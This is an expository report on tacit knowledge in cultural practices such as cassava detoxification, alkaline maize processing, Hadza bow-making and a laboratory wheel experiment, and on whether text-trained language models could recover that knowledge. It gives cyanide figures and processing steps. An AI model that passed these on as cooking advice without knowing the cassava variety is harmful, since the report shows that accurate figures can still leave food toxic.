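# Can text-trained systems recover the tacit adaptive knowledge carried in cultural practices?

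## Knowledge that practitioners use but cannot state, and what reaches a language model

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. The usual example is a cyclist's sense of balance, but customs can carry tacit knowledge too. Traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in the maize meal. The alkaline ash releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from maize. This prevents pellagra, a niacin-deficiency disease. The cooks did not give this reason. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) reports that when interviewers asked about the ash, people called it their "custom" and thought it unnecessary.

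Cooking with ash is a practice, a way of doing something that people learn from others and that a group keeps up. It is also adaptive, which means only that it helps the people who follow it to survive, stay healthy or hold together as a group; an adaptive practice can still be cruel or unjust. A language model is an AI system whose knowledge comes mainly from predicting written text. Whether it can recover the knowledge in a practice like this one, or only what people have written about it, depends on what counts as the knowledge and on what kind of writing the model learned from.

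### What practitioners know and cannot tell

The modern discussion starts with Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, and his first example was skill. A person can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride, which is focal awareness, and has only subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular movements that the ride relies on. The cyclist knows these movements only through what they add to the ride, and cannot attend fully to them without spoiling it.

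People also recognize things using knowledge they cannot fully state. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but Polanyi held that the lists are useless until students learn to apply them at the bedside. In Polanyi's time, the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features. Even a witness who would have recognized the suspect at a glance could get only a rough clue from the file.

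Knowledge that is tacit for the practitioner can be plain to somebody else. Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables but picked out the wrong ones when questioned, although the experimenters knew the rule. Similarly, someone studying a cyclist's motion can identify movements that the cyclist cannot name, and a chemist can explain the ash. Even if the cooks cannot say why they use it, someone else may have written the reason down. On Polanyi's account, outside analysis still leaves out the performance, because a pupil who has the full list of movements must discover how to coordinate them, and instruction does not do this for the pupil.

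In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds by what stops people from stating it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or because an expert does not realise that the learner needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins argues that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can foresee. The three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to a learner. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, for instance, but they cannot judge how far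 a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

Collins's own best-known case is the TEA laser, a high-voltage pulsed gas laser. In its early days, many builders worked from circuit diagrams and stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong. The lead to the top electrode was then long, which gave it high inductance, meaning that it resisted rapid changes of current, and the laser failed. Builders who had spent time with a successful group instead copied its layout, with the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and their lasers might work. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, point out that nobody who copied the layout had to understand inductance, although its inventor probably did. Written explanations became common only later.

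### How a useful practice can arise without a designer

The laser layout probably had an inventor who knew what it was for, but many customs may not have had one. Cultural evolution is change in what a group does as people vary practices, copy them, and keep or drop them over generations. Variation arises when, for example, a cook makes a mistake, has a lucky idea or combines two recipes. Learners then copy selectively. Henrich reviews evidence that children and adults choose whom to copy by signs of success, skill, prestige and age, and that they also tend to copy what most people do. Learners keep what they have copied and pass it on, so the next accident or idea starts from the improved version.

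Au practice like this can spread with little understanding of why it works. Suppose that one cook in ten treats maize with ash, and that the families who eat it look healthier, so learners are 1.2 times as likely to choose a given cook who uses ash as one who doesn't. The odds of ash use start at one to nine and grow by a factor of 1.2 with every round of learning. About 41 per cent of cooks use ash after ten rounds, and about 81 per cent after twenty. No one has to connect the ash with the health, because people copy it along with everything else they copy from a thriving household.

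The result depends on how people copy. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* gives the example of arrowheads. If learners only ever followed the majority, a better arrowhead would never spread, however great its advantage. Given the right mix of habits, many people of ordinary intelligence can, over generations, produce things that no single inventor could. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of inferior versions.

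Survival does not prove that a practice is useful, though. Henrich stresses that the same learning habits can spread harmful practices, and *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) adds that groups, especially small ones, can lose rare know-how by chance. A custom's age is a reason to look for a benefit, but there may not be one.

Many practices that arise in this way are what researchers call causally opaque, meaning that the people who use them cannot tell from the steps what the steps are for. A learner who understands a tool can drop the useless motions, but one who does not must weigh the effort of copying a step, *c*, against the expected loss from leaving it out, *pL*, where *p* is the probability that the step matters and *L* is the loss if it does. Copying is worthwhile whenever *pL* is greater than *c*. If there is one chance in twenty that the ash matters, and illness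 is a hundred times worse than the bother of adding it, the expected loss from leaving it out is five times the effort of adding it, so the cook should add it. The same arithmetic applies to the long processing of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, where a cook's own reasoning may well favor a short cut.

Henrich describes how Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 experienced men into the forests of Panama in 1854, against the advice of the indigenous Cuna, who had lived there for centuries. With nobody to copy, the men could not make working fishhooks or canoes, and they repeatedly poisoned themselves with plants and animals. Six died before a British survey party with Cuna guides found the rest.

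People seem inclined to copy more than they understand. When a demonstrator operates a device whose mechanism is hidden, chimpanzees and children copy all the steps to a similar degree. When the mechanism is visible and some steps are plainly useless, chimpanzees tend to drop those steps while children keep copying them, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. Copying actions that the result does not require is called overimitation. *Social Learning in the Real-World* also found it in adults who did not know they were in an experiment. One explanation it considers is that learners copy everything first and drop mistakes as they gain experience. Learners who copy this way can benefit from information they never detected, as *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* points out.

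Faithful copying is not always necessary. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) had chains of people build baskets to carry as much rice as possible. Some participants could watch others or receive teaching, while others could only examine baskets made earlier in their chain. Those who only examined baskets copied rather loosely, yet their chains' baskets came to hold as much rice as the others. But basket-makers can see at once how much rice a basket holds, while a cook who leaves out the ash gets no such immediate feedback. The case for faithful copying is strongest where the benefit is slow or invisible. Fidelity also varies by subject. According to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, people largely rebuild a story each time they tell it, whereas first names pass on almost unchanged.

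Ritual is opaque in a stronger sense than cooking. The ash used in cooking has a hidden physical link to health. *Religion and Morality* argues that nobody can specify, even in principle, a physical link between ritual actions and their stated goals, and that participants appeal to tradition or the ancestors when anthropologists ask for an explanation. If a ritual has a benefit, it is probably not the goal its participants name.

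### What a language model learns from

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) describes language models as probability models of sequences of symbols. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to make a huge collection of text as probable as possible. For a text of words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, that means raising the sum of log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁ … *w*ₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each word given the words before it. A prompt sets the starting words, and the answer is a sample of what is likely to follow. The model also learns which contexts to treat as alike, so it can respond sensibly to a question that appears nowhere in its training text, but it also loses some distinctions altogether.

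Developers now train many models on images, audio and video as well as text, and on people's ratings of the models' answers. They also train models by trial and error, where the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, such as code that passed its tests. A robot that had practised in a kitchen for years would be a different case from a model that had only read cookbooks. This report asks about text-trained systems, meaning those whose knowledge comes mainly from written text. If they failed to recover the tacit knowledge in cultural practices, machines trained in other ways might still do better.

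Written text includes both descriptions and records of practices. A description is someone's account of what people do or why, such as a cookbook, an ethnographer's report or a chemist's paper on niacin. A record is a trace that the activity itself leaves, such as the transcript of a lesson. A description is limited to what its writer can put into words and thinks worth mentioning. A cook who thinks the ash unnecessary may leave it out of a written recipe, but a complete log of what went into the pot would include it. Records are therefore a more promising source of what practitioners cannot say, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses models to look for it there.

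Records also have gaps. A transcript of a cooking lesson doesn't record how the dough feels, and much of what experts say to each other never enters a training collection. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper from the fringe of their field and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, citing among other reasons its style and the unfamiliar journal. Collins and Thorne attribute such judgements to years of conversation within small, closed groups, to which language models have no access. They allow, however, that a model might reach a similar verdict from the statistics of written physics.

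### Procedure, function and skill

The knowledge in a practice can mean knowledge of its procedure, knowledge of its function, or skill. The procedure is the steps and their order. The function is the effect that explains why keeping a step or practice helps, whether or not anyone knows of that effect. Skill is the ability to carry out the practice successfully in the physical or social world. The maize cooks knew the procedure and had the skill, but did not know the function. A chemist who has never touched maize dough may know only the function.

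A model has the procedure if it gives the steps practitioners follow, in the right order, including those that look pointless. Such an answer will often be recalled from a written description. To show more than recall, the model would have to supply a step that the available descriptions omit, and someone who knows the practice would have to confirm it.

Evidence about function is easier to misread. If a model mentions niacin when asked about wood ash, that is weak evidence, because nutritionists have published the explanation. A better test gives the model only the procedure for a practice whose function appears nowhere in the training text, then compares its answer with an independent measurement such as a chemical assay. The test should also include customs with no known benefit, since a fluent system can produce a plausible purpose for anything. Correct predictions are harder to fake,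 such as what would happen if the cook replaced the ash with another alkali, or if the family got plenty of niacin from other food. A model that has recovered the function should answer such questions correctly more often than one that has only a plausible story.

The evidence for skill at a physical task is an outcome, such as food that is safe to eat or a laser that fires, so a written answer is not enough. A text-trained system has no hands, so a person has to carry out its instructions in the test, and that person's own dexterity fills part of the gap that Polanyi described. Measuring the model's contribution therefore requires a comparison with similar people who work without it. When the practice consists of words, as tutoring does, a model can perform it directly, and the evidence is what the pupil learns.

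### Two views of what models hold

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, and reject the picture of them as minds in the making. A large model compresses what people have written into something that others can query and rearrange, much as a market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2026), in the talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls the result mechanised or prosthetic tradition.

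This view implies that language models may handle the customs of small communities poorly. Training for good average performance means accepting worse performance on rare cases, as Farrell and Shalizi explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), and the model may give no sign that it is dealing with one. A custom that three ethnographers have described is a rare case. However, Farrell and colleagues expect that large models could do more than repeat existing texts, by helping to find patterns across many of them that no single reader has noticed.

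The philosopher Céline Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge of their own, in a sense Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule where an observer can read it off. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs fit, whatever happens inside. It has tacit knowledge if nobody can read the rule off, but a common inner mechanism produces all the outputs the rule covers.

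Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The first, semantic description, is that inputs and outputs must mean something. The second, causal systematicity, is that inputs that share a meaning, such as all questions about where the Eiffel Tower stands, must go through the same internal cause. The third, syntactic structure, is that those inputs must share a property that directs them to that cause. Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and Budding relaxes the condition by arguing that inputs with similar meanings only need to have similar lists.

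Budding's evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights that seemed to store a single fact in a language model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model also gave the new location in response to paraphrased prompts, and it placed the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. Unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. A system that had memorised sentences one by one would have changed only the targeted sentence. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases or leave other facts alone, a later team found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, and the model, GPT-J, was an early one.

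These views conflict less than they seem to, because Farrell and colleagues are concerned with where a model's information comes from, and Budding with the form in which the model holds it. A model could learn a rule entirely from other people's writing and still hold it as one inner mechanism. The Eiffel Tower's location is also not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, since anyone who knows it can state it. The experiment bears on whether a model can hold rules in unstated form, but leaves open whether it can learn what people are unable to state.

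Grammar is a better case for that. Speakers follow rules of syntax that they could not formulate, and Budding reports fairly robust evidence that language models represent such rules. Shalizi grants that large models have also learned nearly all of the formulas of a tradition, such as the conventions of scientific papers, though many go unstated even among people steeped in the tradition. But people carry out both of these practices in text, so the text is a record of the practice itself, whereas a page about cooking maize only describes the cooking. Unstated knowledge may therefore reach a model fairly easily when people practice it in words, but only by inference, if at all, when the practice is physical work such as cooking.

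### Value learning

The same problem arises in value learning, where an AI system infers what people value from their words, choices or behaviour. One widely used source is the ratings of model outputs that Farrell and colleagues describe, which come from tens of thousands of workers. If a system asked the maize cooks which parts of their cooking mattered, they would tell it that the ash was unnecessary. It could then recommend a quicker recipe that fitted everything they had said but exposed them to pellagra. A system that learned from their behaviour would keep the ash, but it would also keep a harmful custom that people followed just as regularly. Knowing what each custom does would help to distinguish useful ones from harmful ones, but it would not settle whether a practice that helps a group is good, or fair to everyone in it.

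## Cassava and maize: food processing that removes dangers the cooks cannot name

Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that feeds more than 750 million people. According to *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems* (McKey, Cavagnaro et al., 2010), it is the only staple food crop that can kill people who prepare it incorrectly. The root contains cyanogens, compounds that can release cyanide. Varieties with less than about 100 milligrams of potential cyanide per kilogram of fresh root count as sweet and are safe to eat boiled or roasted. Bitter varieties contain more and need much longer processing.

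The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon have sweet cassava but mainly grow the bitter kind. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, compared the two in ten Tukanoan gardens and one control garden and found that the bitter plants yielded more. The most likely reason is that they resist disease or insects better. Bitter cassava is also more poisonous, so the Tukanoans have to remove the poison before eating it.

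### From poisonous root to bread

Tukanoan women scrape cassava roots, grate them, and wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, starch and fiber. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fiber to stand for two more days before baking them. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints Joseph Henrich's account of this process, which takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

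The main cyanogen in cassava is linamarin. It sits inside the plant's cells, while linamarase, the enzyme that breaks it down, sits in the cell walls. Grating tears the cells open and brings the two together. The linamarin turns into an unstable compound, acetone cyanohydrin, which breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so washing and pressing remove much of it, and heat drives off more. Peeling the root also helps. *Naturally Occurring Plant Food Toxicants and the Role of Food Processing Methods* reports 650 parts per million of cyanide in the peel of bitter cassava and 310 in the pulp.

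The order of the steps matters. A cook who boils the whole root first destroys the enzyme but leaves much of the linamarin, and gut bacteria can then release the cyanide after the meal. The United Nations food agency, the FAO, reports an experiment in which boiling cassava chips for 25 minutes removed over 90 per cent of the free cyanide but only 55 per cent of the cyanide bound in compounds such as linamarin. Since free cyanide made up about a tenth of the total, boiling left roughly 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or a little over 40 per cent, of the cyanide in the food. A European safety review, *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, reports that boiling, steaming, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves 50 per cent or more.

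The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide in Tukanoan cassava at successive stages of processing and found that it fell at each one. McKey and colleagues, citing Dufour's work from 1989, report that indigenous Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99 per cent of the cyanogens. *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* (2010) gives figures for each stage of making two Brazilian flours, one from roots ground without soaking and one from roots soaked in water first. The steps are similar to the Tukanoan ones but not identical.

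| Dry flour | Cyanide (mg/kg) | Soaked flour | Cyanide (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh root | 160 | Fresh root | 321 |
| After grinding | 149 | After four days in water | 64 |
| After pressing | 68 | After grinding | 50 |
| After roasting | 5 | After pressing | 36 |
| | | Finished flour | 9 |

Both flours lose about 97 per cent of their cyanide and end up below 10 milligrams per kilogram, the international limit for cassava flour. *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots*, a 2026 review, reports that fresh bitter roots often contain 100 to 500 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. At the top of that range, a cook has to remove 98 per cent of it to reach the limit, which leaves little room for short cuts.

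It is also hard to see what each step in making the dry flour is for. Grinding allows the enzyme to reach the linamarin, and without it the press and the roasting pan would have much less free cyanide to remove. But *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports that grinding lowers the total by only 7 per cent, so someone who didn't know the chemistry might conclude that it hardly matters. Because measuring after each stage shows only when the cyanide leaves, finding out what a step contributes requires running the whole process without it and testing the food at the end.

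### What one cook could find out

A Tukanoan girl who learns to make cassava bread will rarely, if ever, have seen anybody with cyanide poisoning, because the processing prevents it. Even in a village where it worked badly, she would struggle to connect the illness to cassava. The chronic effects, which include goiter, nerve damage and paralysis of the legs, appear after years of eating cassava that tasted fine.

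Henrich imagines a mother who decides to think for herself about the long procedure for preparing cassava. She concludes that its purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and she tries leaving steps out. A much shorter process removes the bitterness, and nobody vomits or has stomach pains. As far as she can tell, the experiment has succeeded, and she has hours more each day for her children, but her family falls ill years or decades later.

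Henrich infers from this that people must often copy on trust. Individuals cannot work out which steps matter, so over human history the people who trusted inherited practice over their own judgement did well. Copying healthier families then favours good procedures over bad ones.

Some farmers, however, do know that cassava is poisonous. *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels* (Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and colleagues, 2004) reports that farmers in Malawi sort their varieties by how dangerous they think the raw roots are, and that they associate the danger with bitterness. Bitterer roots do tend to contain more of the compounds that release cyanide. In a Nigerian survey that McKey and colleagues cite, by contrast, over 90 per cent of farmers and 70 per cent of food processors did not regard cassava or its products as toxic. People there make most of their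 cassava into gari, a food whose preparation removes the cyanide especially well. Farmers can learn about the danger of raw bitter roots and put it into words, because the roots taste bitter and cause sudden sickness. The slow poisoning from half-processed roots is much harder to discover, especially where people process the roots well.

### Taste, storage and experiment

Henrich's argument depends on the cook having no good reason of her own for the long process. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin suggest that she may have one. They wrote to Dufour to ask whether the two days of standing affected the taste. Dufour replied that the delay improves fermentation, giving the bread a more sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture, and that people often commented on how well a woman's bread turned out. Since the wait takes hardly any effort,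 a cook could choose it for the better bread without taking the tradition on faith.

Mercier and Morin concede that the custom may have come before the taste for it, since people tend to like the food they grew up with. They suggest giving people from several cultures bread made from rested and unrested mash. If nearly everyone preferred the bread from rested mash, cooks could have kept resting the mash without trusting anybody.

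Taste explains why cooks wait better than it explains why they do so much work. Mercier and Morin say that the laborious early steps have obvious benefits, because they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. On Henrich's account, though, plain boiling achieves both with far less labor, so these benefits alone cannot explain why women spend hours grating and washing. Storage may be a better explanation, because cassava roots spoil very soon after harvest, while flour and bread keep. McKey and colleagues describe a hypothesis in which people first grated and pressed sweet cassava to make food that would last. On this hypothesis, the processing also happened to remove cyanide, so farmers no longer needed to avoid toxic plants, and the higher-yielding bitter varieties could spread. In that case, nobody had to discover how to detoxify bitter cassava, because people were already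 using the method before they grew it. Testing this would require genetic evidence on whether the sweet varieties came first.

Other critics think Henrich is unfair to reasoning when he compares one woman's experiment with a method that took many generations to develop, because people can also observe, tinker and pass on their results for generations. They add that a shorter process has real advantages, such as the hours it saves, which somebody would have to weigh against the illness. The history of cassava in Africa partly supports them. The crop arrived about 400 years ago, probably without all the Amazonian know-how, and African farmers developed their own techniques, many of which remove cyanide just as effectively. But nobody recorded how they did this. The techniques could have come from deliberate experiment or from generations of people copying their healthier neighbors.

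The philosopher Tim Lewens, in a 2018 article that Mercier and Morin quote, notes that Henrich appeals to selection because it could provide a "hidden hand" explanation where foresight seems unavailable. Henrich's case is therefore partly an argument by elimination, and each benefit that a cook could have seen for herself weakens it. If Tukanoan women kept the process for its bread and storable flour, their foresight explains much of what Henrich attributes to selection.

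But none of these replies shows that the cook knows about the slow poison. A woman who lets the mash stand because the bread tastes better has a good reason for the step, but she still does not know that it protects her family's health. An observer also cannot tell from her work alone whether she values health, taste or her neighbors' praise. If an ethnographer writes down her reason, a language model can learn from it that resting the mash improves the bread, but not that it also protects the people who eat it.

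### When the processing falls short

Konzo is an irreversible paralysis of the lower legs that occurs in the poorest cassava-dependent parts of Africa. Children and women of childbearing age are most at risk. The cause is too much cyanide combined with too little protein. The body uses sulphur from two amino acids, methionine and cysteine, to turn cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less toxic and can be excreted. If the diet contains too little of these amino acids, some of the cyanide instead becomes cyanate, a nerve poison that McKey and colleagues describe as a likely cause of the paralysis.

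Droughts have set off many of the epidemics because they raise people's cyanide intake and make protein scarce. Bitter cassava survives when other crops die, so people eat more of it. The plants also produce more cyanogens when they are short of water, and hungry people shorten the processing. Flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year, about four times the World Health Organization's recommended maximum of 10, and between 100 and 200 in a drought year. After the 1981 drought, researchers found signs of very high cyanide intake in the urine of schoolchildren who seemed healthy, which suggests that parents would have had little warning of the danger.

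Trade can have the same effect as drought. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, a new road to the capital made cassava the main cash crop, and people changed and shortened their processing. Hans Rosling, a district doctor in Mozambique during the 1981 epidemic, described a similar pressure in *Factfulness*, in a passage quoted in a reader comment on Mercier and Morin's essay. The harvest had been terrible, and the government was buying processed cassava at the highest price ever. Poor farmers sold everything they had and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields. Rosling writes that everyone had always known cassava needed three days of processing.

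These farmers knew the procedure and knew they should follow it. Some konzo victims' families took the short cut because they were hungry. McKey and colleagues conclude that most such failures in Africa come from a lack of choice rather than a lack of knowledge. Konzo is therefore strong evidence that the processing matters, but weaker evidence for Henrich's story of a cook who reasons that she can skip a necessary step.

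The good health of the Amazonians may depend on their diet as well as their processing methods. Many African methods work as well as theirs, and cassava foods from both continents contain some leftover cyanide, so processing alone may not account for the absence of konzo in South America. Amazonians eat a lot of fish, which supplies the sulphur-containing amino acids. Mozambique's coast largely escaped the 1981 epidemic, probably for the same reason. McKey and colleagues found no South American studies of cyanide or its by-products in people's blood or urine, so they leave the question open. They also point out that mercury pollution in Amazonian rivers could lead people to eat less fish, which would make the same bread more dangerous.

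### Maize without the lime

Cooks in Mexico and Central America traditionally simmer maize in water with lime, an alkaline mineral. Lime, like wood ash, frees the niacin in maize from compounds that humans cannot digest.

After 1492, maize spread to Europe, mostly without the alkaline treatment, and later became the cheapest food of the poor in parts of Spain and Italy. In 1735 the Spanish physician Gaspar Casal described a disease among poor peasants in Asturias who lived largely on maize. Italian doctors later called it pellagra, from words for rough skin. It causes rashes, diarrhea and dementia, and can kill. In the early twentieth century it became common in the American South, where many poor families lived on cornmeal with little meat or milk.

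Europeans could grow, mill and cook maize, and untreated maize makes a good porridge, so nothing seemed to be missing. Lime helps ground maize form a dough that holds together as a tortilla, which is a visible benefit for a Mexican cook but no use to someone making polenta. This fits Mercier and Morin's suggestion that cooks keep a protective step for reasons they can taste or feel. Cooks who made porridge instead of tortillas no longer had that reason to use lime, so they went without its protection.

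European and American doctors took about two centuries to find the cause of pellagra. Many blamed spoiled maize or an infection. From 1914, Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service showed that a better diet, with foods such as milk and meat, prevented and cured the disease, and in 1937 Conrad Elvehjem's laboratory identified niacin as the missing nutrient. Henrich's chapter, in the University of Notre Dame's reprint, lists pellagra among the consequences of dropping steps that seem unnecessary. Maize is in some ways a better example for Henrich than cassava. African farmers could recognize that raw cassava was dangerous because it was bitter and made people sick suddenly, and they developed effective treatments of their own. Untreated maize is not bitter and does not cause sudden sickness, and Europeans who depended on it kept falling ill for generations.

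### Where a model's explanation comes from

If a language model correctly explains why Tukanoans grate cassava before heating it, or why Mexicans add lime to maize, it may have learned this from chemists' explanations, which have been published many times, rather than from the practice. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* states in its abstract that crushing works by bringing linamarin into contact with linamarase. Food Standards Australia New Zealand gives the public a method of grinding the peeled root into flour, mixing it with one and a quarter times its weight in water, and leaving it in a layer no more than a centimeter thick for five hours at 30°C. A model could learn the explanation from sources like these without being trained on any text about Tukanoan cooking. Its answer would then reflect scientists' findings about the practice, which are useful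 but are not the cooks' own tacit knowledge.

The most direct way to separate the two sources, the chemistry of cassava and accounts of how people process it, is to control the training data. Researchers could train four otherwise identical models, one on both sources, one on only the chemistry, one on only the accounts, and one on neither. Each model would then rank twelve shortened versions of the process by how much cyanide they would leave in the food. A laboratory would prepare all twelve and measure the cyanide left in each.

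If the model with only the accounts clearly beat the model with neither, the accounts must contain information about the function that their writers did not state. If the model with only the chemistry did as well as the model with both, the accounts added nothing to this task. The filtering would be laborious because Dufour's publications, for example, mix cooking with chemistry, and the researchers would also have to remove what chemists have written about other plants that contain cyanide. They could test small models first, although a failure might reflect the models' size rather than the content of the texts.

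For maize, researchers could run the test by training a model only on text from before 1914, when Goldberger had not yet begun his dietary studies of pellagra and nobody had identified niacin as the cure. That text would include recipes with lime and ash, travelers' descriptions of Mexican kitchens, and medical reports on pellagra in Italy and Spain. The model would have to pick the step that protected people who ate maize from a list that also included harmless local habits. Some early writer may have guessed the answer, so the researchers would need to find and remove such guesses from the training text. They would also need to ask about other foods and diseases, because a single correct choice from a short list could be luck.

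Testing whether a model's advice makes food safe requires a different experiment from testing where the model learned its chemistry. People who normally cook cassava would follow the model's instructions using roots of known toxicity, others would cook without the model, and a laboratory would measure the toxicity of both sets of meals. Published tests of AI advice on bitter cassava or untreated maize are hard to find, even though much could go wrong. Australian rules require shops to tell customers to peel cassava and cook it fully. This advice is sound for sweet cassava, but a model trained mostly on English-language cooking pages might also give it to people cooking bitter cassava. If a bitter root contained 320 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram, ordinary boiling would leave well over 100.

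Correct figures can also mislead. Food Standards Australia New Zealand says that three days of soaking followed by three days of drying removes around 86 per cent of the compounds that release cyanide. A model could repeat this figure accurately, and a cook might reasonably conclude that the food was safe. But the same bitter root would still contain about 45 milligrams per kilogram, more than four times the limit, before allowing for the water lost in drying. Giving safe advice would require finding out which variety the cook has, and probably what else the family eats.

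## Hadza bows and a laboratory wheel: improvement without understanding

Nobody recorded how people developed their methods for processing cassava, so it is hard to tell how much they understood while improving them. Bows offer better evidence, because researchers can question people who still make and use them. In a laboratory, researchers can also follow a design from the first attempt and test everyone who works on it.

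### What Hadza bow-makers know

The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in north-central Tanzania. Over 95 per cent of the men own a bow, and boys as young as three copy how their elders make them. The bows are powerful. In a target-shooting contest among ten Hadza men, drawing the bows took an average force of 311 newtons, about the weight of 32 kilograms, and the arrows flew at about 45 meters per second.

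A change that improves one property of a bow often makes another worse. Increasing the brace height, the distance between the string and the inside of the bow, usually slows the arrow because the string pushes it over a shorter distance. But it can also make the bow quieter, which helps when hunting animals that might run.

In 2021 the anthropologists Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood published a study of whether the makers understand such effects. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, from ASU News, gives two of the questions, which were whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, and if the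 brace height were greater. The researchers then compared the answers with the results of experiments and engineering studies.

The makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some important design choices seemed to follow custom. No individuals stood out as experts on the mechanics, and older makers did not know measurably more than younger ones. Older makers should know more if makers work out the mechanics from experience, although a sample of 64 could miss a small difference.

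Harris and colleagues tested two accounts of how people come to have complex tools. In the "cognitive niche" account, people invent and refine tools by understanding cause and effect. In the "cultural niche" account, improvements build up over generations among people who may not know why they work. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, takes the results to suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Harris told ASU News that both accounts can be true, since the makers were more likely to understand some features of their equipment than others.

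Interviews measure only what makers can predict in words. Like Polanyi's cyclist, a maker could give the wrong answer about brace height and still adjust the string correctly by feel or sound. Interviews with today's makers also cannot show what earlier makers knew, and some of the people who developed the bow may have understood it better than today's makers do.

### A wheel that improved over five generations

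In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment, run in Lille, that avoided the second problem. They built a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track about a meter long. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements. Each participant, usually a student, had five attempts to make the wheel roll faster.

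The participants worked in chains of five, with each person standing for one generation. Everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and how fast the wheel had rolled with each. The participants' pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements.

The wheel's moment of inertia and center of mass determine its speed. The moment of inertia is how strongly the wheel resists being turned, and it is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The center of mass matters because the wheel starts faster when it is heavier on the side facing down the slope, which happens when the top and right-hand weights sit farther out than the others. But moving weights outward also raises the moment of inertia, so the best arrangement has most of the weights close to the axle and one or two a little farther out.

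Across 14 chains, average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, cutting the time for a run from about 29 seconds to about 25. The fastest possible speed was about 154 meters per hour, so the chains made about 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

After their five attempts, the participants took a test of understanding. For each of ten pairs of wheels, they had to say which wheel would be faster or that there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in center of mass. The first generation averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47, compared with about 3.3 for guessing. The fifth generation had much better wheels than the first but did not understand them any better.

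However, participants tended to balance the weights or shift them towards the top right, where they help the wheel start, rather than arranging them at random. These rough intuitions probably sped up the improvement, even though few participants could have explained the wheel correctly.

### What written theories did to the people who read them

Derex's team also ran 14 chains in which each participant wrote a theory for the next. The theory had to begin "The wheel covers the distance faster when" and stay under 340 characters. These chains are especially relevant to language models because participants received both a record of what someone had done and a description of why it worked.

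Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 participants who inherited a theory, 15 received one about inertia alone, 17 received one about the center of mass alone, 18 received one that covered neither, and only six received one that covered both.

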